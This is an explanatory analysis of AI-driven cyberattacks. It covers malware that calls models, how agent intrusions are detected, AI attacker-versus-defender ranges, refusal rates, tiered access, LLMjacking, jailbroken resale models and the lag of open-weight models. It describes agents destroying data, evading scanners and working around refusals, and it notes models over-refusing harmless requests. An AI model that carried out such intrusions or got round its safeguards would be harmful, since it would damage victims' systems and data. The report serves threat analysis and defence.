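PROMPTSTEAL is Google's name for LAMEHUG, the malware found in Ukraine. The two families known from real attacks use a model to find things, while PROMPTFLUX, which was designed to evade detection, never got past testing. In February 2026 Google said it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from such experiments.

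Some dismissals of AI-developed malware went too far. The title of Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) fits PROMPTFLUX, but Google had seen three of the five in real operations. Assured Intelligence reported that more than half of the leading scanners detected QUIETVAULT and just over a third detected the experimental program PROMPTLOCK. Most scanners therefore missed PROMPTLOCK, though monitoring software might still have stopped it once it ran.

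Attackers have also used models to write code in advance that disguises malware. In the same May report, Google described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that attackers were using against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained harmless code that a model had probably written to make them look innocent. Comments in CANFAIL identified the parts that did nothing, and LONGSTREAM checked 32 times whether daylight saving time was in effect. An analyst who has the file will quickly recognise this code as a disguise, but the comments don't show whether the malware got past the victims' scanners.

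### Fast and noisy

When an agent conducts the intrusion itself, its behaviour matters more to detection than its code. In November 2026, Google judged that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave "recognizable identifiers" and "code-level traces", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, and Google's security team has written rules that detect ARTEX by its behaviour and the volume of its activity. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the monitoring company Exabeam, told the magazine that changes in volume can expose an attack even when the intruder uses legitimate tools and valid passwords. For example, a clerk's account that normally opens forty files a day might open four thousand in a morning when an agent is using it.

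Traces help only if someone acts on them in time. As Otto put it, the tools leave noisy traces "even as they succeed on their own". JADEPUFFER's agent explained its actions in code comments, which helped Sysdig's analysts afterwards, but it still destroyed a company's data. Similar clues, including tutorial-style notes and an invented severity score, helped Google recognise a criminal's zero-day exploit as a model's work.

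An attacker can get away with the noise if the attack is short. The PaperCut agents that took over whole networks needed between 5 and 144 minutes, and few companies of the wholesaler's size could investigate an alert and respond that quickly at night. Longer attacks can also survive, as the two-week attack on the European telecommunications company did.

The Toronto worm is weaker evidence about stealth because its designers deliberately left out concealment. The research and advisory firm Forrester judged in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that a real company would probably have found the worm easy to detect, since it moved slowly and failed often. The firm also warned that criminals would include concealment. The experiment therefore can't show how well a model would hide a worm if asked to.

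### Why stealth is hard to learn by trial

An agent that writes a faulty exploit usually finds out within seconds, but it may not find out that a defender has noticed it, because the network can look exactly the same from inside either way. Some defenders deliberately keep quiet, including anyone who runs a decoy machine.

When an AI agent does get a sign that it has been detected, the sign is often a blocked connection or a cancelled account, and by then the attack may be over. The agent can also misread the sign, because a password that the IT department has just cancelled may produce the same error message as one the agent copied wrongly.

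Even a small chance that each action leads a defender to step in adds up over a long attack. If that chance is *d* and the actions are independent, an agent completes *n* actions without interruption with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Suppose *d* is 1%, an invented figure. In the retry calculation, an agent that succeeds on 95% of its tries needs about 34 tries to complete 32 steps, so it would finish without interruption 71% of the time. One that succeeds on 44% needs about 73 tries and would finish 48% of the time. An agent that sends 600 programs, as JADEPUFFER's did, would finish about once in 400 attacks. JADEPUFFER's agent was not stopped, so probably almost nobody was watching the second server.

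The same figures explain why practice helps so little. To be 95% confident that an action gives the agent away less than 1% of the time, an attacker would need about 300 uses without a detection, and would have to know there had been none, which defenders don't disclose. Scanning for known patterns is an exception, since a scanner returns its result on a file immediately, but of the four defences it is the one defenders could most easily do without.

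In Netskope's virtual-machine test, programs had to recognise an analyst's machine, and the researchers could check whether they were right. Nobody can check an intrusion this way while it is happening.

### Tests with nobody to hide from

No defender could respond to the attacker in AISI's two ranges, the Toronto worm's network or CyberPersistBench. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard versions of two other popular tests, Hack The Box's Pro Labs and MHBench, also have no defender who adapts. Mamun and colleagues saw "a critical gap" in what researchers know about agents facing defences that respond.

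An agent could therefore score very highly on these tests while setting off every alarm in the building.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, tried to fill this gap by running attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. It had an hour on two MHBench networks to collect flags, planted items that prove how far an intruder got.

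Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags on a network of 6 machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30. A defender on a single well-placed machine reduced this to 4 flags on the small network. It made almost no difference on the large one, where the attacker went through other machines with the same flaw and captured between 18 and 21. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing on either network. One defender with control of all 30 machines cost only $1.31 in model fees.

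The zeros overstate the defenders' success, because on the large network the defenders left every server unreachable. The score counted captured flags and had no penalty for leaving the company unable to use its own computers. The wholesaler could hardly shut down its order system every time it received an alert. The result also has little to do with stealth, because the defenders blocked the entry points before the attacker made any progress.

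Two other networks, from a company that runs cyber exercises for military and government clients, were more realistic. On these, the researchers counted the machines the attacker gained full control of. They also tried a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, which seems from its name to be Alias Robotics' own.

| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
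| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Health provider and government agency | both organisations, over about 48 hours in several sessions | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

The attacker was conspicuous. On the second network, its activity set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes, and the Opus defender had shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying and failing to get back in. A defender like this at the wholesaler would stop an intruder who needed 144 minutes to take over the network, but not one who needed five.

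The defending agents were much better at detecting an intruder than at removing one. On the technology company's network, they detected the attacker but failed to stop it. The Opus defender detected it after about two hours, blocked its address and changed every user's password. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker found the new user passwords in that system's records. The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker in about 20 minutes but then locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender.

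The defenders may not be the reason for the zeros on the second network. Most of alias2-mini's measures there protected the wrong machines, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit strong passwords and other existing settings. Those settings were presumably also in place in the first undefended session, when the attacker took three machines in just over four hours. Results evidently vary from run to run, and each defender had only one run per network. The Opus defender's success may therefore owe something to luck or to the same settings. The defenders also had a 30-minute head start, administrator access and complete maps of the network. The wholesaler's IT staff know their own network, but they won't get half an hour's warning of an attack.

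Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect better models to help both sides, and cite an earlier contest in which there was no statistically significant difference between AI attackers and AI defenders. That result applies only to systems with an AI defender installed.

AI defenders also have reliability problems. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested two defending agents in 18 trials of an attack modelled on DarkSide, a ransomware family. The defenders contained the attack in 13 trials. In four of the other five, the software rejected the model's report because it did not fit the required format, and in the last the model chose to take no action. The test measures how well AI can defend, so it is little help in judging how well an AI attacker can hide.

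### Whether agents will become quieter

Google expects "increased stealth and sophistication" as the tools and their models improve, according to Help Net Security. This seems likely, partly because the current noise comes from the tools as much as from the models. Engineers built frameworks like ARTEX for authorised tests, where noise often doesn't matter, so the noise these frameworks make is poor evidence of how quietly a model could operate.

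Agents may also become quieter without anyone working on stealth. Failed attempts cause much of the noise, so an agent that succeeds more often gives defenders less to notice. The 2026 gains on AISI's ranges suggest that this is already happening, although nobody appears to have measured how many alerts the newest models trigger.

Forrester raised the possibility, which it called speculative, that models will produce unfamiliar attack tools faster than human analysts can classify them. Faster models would also leave monitoring software less time to react. But attackers probably can't become much quieter without slowing down, because the volume of their activity helps give them away. A slower agent would have to keep its foothold for longer, through restarts and password changes, and the wholesaler's two IT people would have a working week to notice it instead of one Saturday night.

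## Are refusals, model access and cost the next obstacles?

Even if an agent hid well and repaired its own mistakes, its operator would still have to find a model that will do the work, get an account or a computer to run it, and pay for it. After GPT-5 answered a malicious request with a harmless program, Netskope expected refusals to become the main difficulty.

### What the newest models refuse

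Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tested this training with prompts that other AI models had written to trick earlier GPT models into giving harmful help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the prompts about cyberattacks and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with Astra in September.

The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were designed to attack its predecessors, although half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of the training. But the test left out the separate software that scans conversations with Astra and blocks some answers, as well as OpenAI's ability to restrict or ban accounts that keep asking for dangerous help.

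Vetted defenders get much more help. OpenAI runs an access programme for them called Daybreak, and the table shows how many requests the models completed for ordinary users and for members of the programme's lower tier, Daybreak Blue.

| Request | Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that proves a flaw is real | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Exploit that proves a flaw is real | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
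| Mock attack to test defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Mock attack to test defences | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra can evidently write these exploits, and OpenAI decides who gets them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the widely released version reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits.

OpenAI is even stricter with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of these for ordinary users and 2% for Daybreak Blue members, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra completed 3.5% for Daybreak Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI reserves for the upper tier, answered 95%.

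Anthropic divides its users in a similar way. It released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk cyber tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and is open to a limited set of users. Claude Opus 5, which in some cases approaches Mythos 5 in cyber skills, has default safeguards similar to Fable 5's, according to its documentation as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5*.

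Refusals probably hinder some stages of an attack more than others. *Section 3*, a summary of the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three categories of activity that Anthropic monitored: developing computer worms, which it describes as having virtually no benign purpose; developing exploits, which has some; and looking for flaws, which people often do for good reasons. A developer can refuse to help with worms with little inconvenience to legitimate users. It can hardly refuse to help people log in to a server, read a list of files or copy a database, which is most of what an agent inside the tile wholesaler's network would do.

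Stricter refusals also hurt defenders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Axios reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates.

A refusal partway through an attack acts like a failure that retrying can't fix. Codex blocked 11% of the persistence tasks in CyberPersistBench. If a model refused a random 11% of attack steps, and refused them again on every retry, fewer than 3% of 32-step attacks would finish. Real attacks would do better, partly because many steps look like ordinary administration and partly because some attackers have access to more than one model, as exploit_agent's operator did.

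The safeguards also have gaps. OpenAI searched for bypasses with access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguard rules, found new ways of getting help with exploits, and then added countermeasures. Four outside security firms found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI reported these results about its own product, and they can't show how many bypasses remain.

### What closing an account can stop

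A provider that notices an attack can close the account behind it. This disrupts malware that calls a model most, because all the copies on victims' machines may depend on the same few accounts, and the attacker may have no way to give them a new one. An agent on the attacker's own server is easier to keep running, since its operator only has to connect it to another account.

Many of those accounts belong to someone else. Security companies call it LLMjacking when attackers take over a company's paid access to a model and leave the company with the bill. Google's Mandiant incident responders handled several cases in 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases and reached $1 million in the worst before the attackers lost access.

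Resellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", collect and sell stolen access. One of them, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. A supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Some sellers promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

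Stolen model access doesn't last long once someone notices it. Help Net Security describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that made millions of calls over about 24 hours before it lost its stolen credentials. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports a case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to limit them.

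Twenty-four hours would be enough for many attacks. The PaperCut agents took over whole networks in 144 minutes or less, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. But the Toronto worm needed about five days to reach half its network, and it would have lost its model on the first day. The 24 hours may be shorter than usual, because millions of calls are easy to notice. A single intrusion makes far fewer, so the owner might not notice it until the monthly bill.

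A stolen account normally keeps its owner's restrictions, so an attacker who steals the wholesaler's chatbot subscription gets the version of Astra that refuses to write exploits. Google says the resellers also offer "jailbroken" models, whose refusals somebody claims to have defeated, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well they work. An account belonging to a vetted defender would be worth more. OpenAI counts the theft of such accounts among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to use stronger account security.

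TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one intruder installed a backdoor that used stolen access to consult a hosted model about its instructions and then carried out commands on the machine. Cancelling that access would presumably leave the backdoor with nothing to make its decisions.

### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker can avoid account closures by running an open-weight model. The developer can't withdraw the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. When AISI tested recent open-weight models, refusals were hardly an obstacle.

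These models are weaker than the best closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

| Open-weight model | Short hacking tasks | The Last Ones, the 32-step network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
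| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The last entry doesn't fit the headline estimate. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not the strongest closed model at hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag was therefore longer than seven months on the test that most resembles a full attack. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also thought its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

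This lag limits how long each restriction helps. If a developer restricts a model's hacking skills and an open-weight model matches them six months later, the restriction then protects almost nobody. By that time the developer probably has a better model to restrict, so attackers who rely on open-weight models stay several months behind but are never shut out. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means open-weight models can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models can.

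If the same lag holds after GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early January and early April 2027, though it could easily take longer. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it was the best open-weight model they had seen at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not block work on exploits.

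The extra months help only defenders who use them. A software maker can use a restricted model to find flaws and release patches before attackers have a comparable model. Those patches would do little to protect the wholesaler, which is slow to install them.

Open-weight models also need hardware, and the stronger ones need powerful GPUs. Attackers can hijack these, as the Toronto worm did in part of its test. LB.ua reports that criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there, and that one case involved a Chinese espionage group. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an intruder in another company's cloud account asked the provider for a larger GPU allowance.

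Others use a model that someone has left unprotected. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* describes attackers who powered an automated attack tool with an open-weight model on a server that anyone could use without logging in. Sysdig, which discovered the activity, saw them test the tool but not use it against anyone else.

### What an attack costs

AISI published what its test attacks cost at model developers' advertised prices. The table compares each open-weight model with the closed model it matched on short tasks.

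| Models compared | Attempt on the 32-step network (100 million tokens) | Short task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so real costs may differ. The low price of a DeepSeek attempt is also less of an advantage because the model got less far.

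Attackers care about the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. If an $85 attempt works one time in ten, each success costs $850. That is trivial next to the $200,000 the group hopes to get from the tile wholesaler, but far too much for a stolen login that sells for $10. Cost therefore limits long attacks on low-value targets. In a campaign like PaperCut, attackers avoid most of this cost by working out the attack once and reusing it on hundreds of victims.

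The division also means that cost falls as models become more reliable. In OpenAI's system card, Irregular estimates that Astra cost roughly a third as much per solved challenge as GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. So once models are reliable, cost is unlikely to remain an obstacle for long unless developers raise their prices.

Stolen access can make an attack even cheaper. Google found resellers charging between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost between about $7 and $1,830 at those prices. However, nobody has shown that such a reseller could supply that model without its safeguards.

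The $1 million bills are a poor guide to what an attack costs, because many of the tokens went to resellers' customers, who may only want a cheap coding assistant. The resale market is more useful as evidence that good models are scarce for people who can't or won't pay for them. Mitchell reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026 as demand rose. That increase would be hard to explain if free open-weight models were good enough for every buyer.

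### Whether these obstacles outlast unreliability

For attackers who depend on OpenAI's hosted models, the best evidence that refusals will remain an obstacle for longer than unreliability comes from two successive models. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but it also refused far more of the adversarial cyber prompts. AISI had switched off Astra's safeguards for its test, which a criminal with an ordinary account can't do.

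Recent attacks support the opposite claim, that open-weight models remove the obstacle. The agents in the PaperCut campaign and the European telecommunications attack used DeepSeek models, and JADEPUFFER's agent may also have used an open-weight model. The attackers may have chosen them because they were cheap, not because other models refused. Either way, the PaperCut agents succeeded without the best model available.

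Refusals and closed accounts will therefore probably do little to protect targets with published flaws, such as the wholesaler. They will probably do more to protect well-defended networks, because no open-weight model appears to have finished anything like Zero Energy, and an attacker who wants Astra's abilities without its safeguards may have to wait until 2027 or later.

Even then, the attacker would get a model with uneven skills. In one group of Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion. It also never broke into a fully hardened target.
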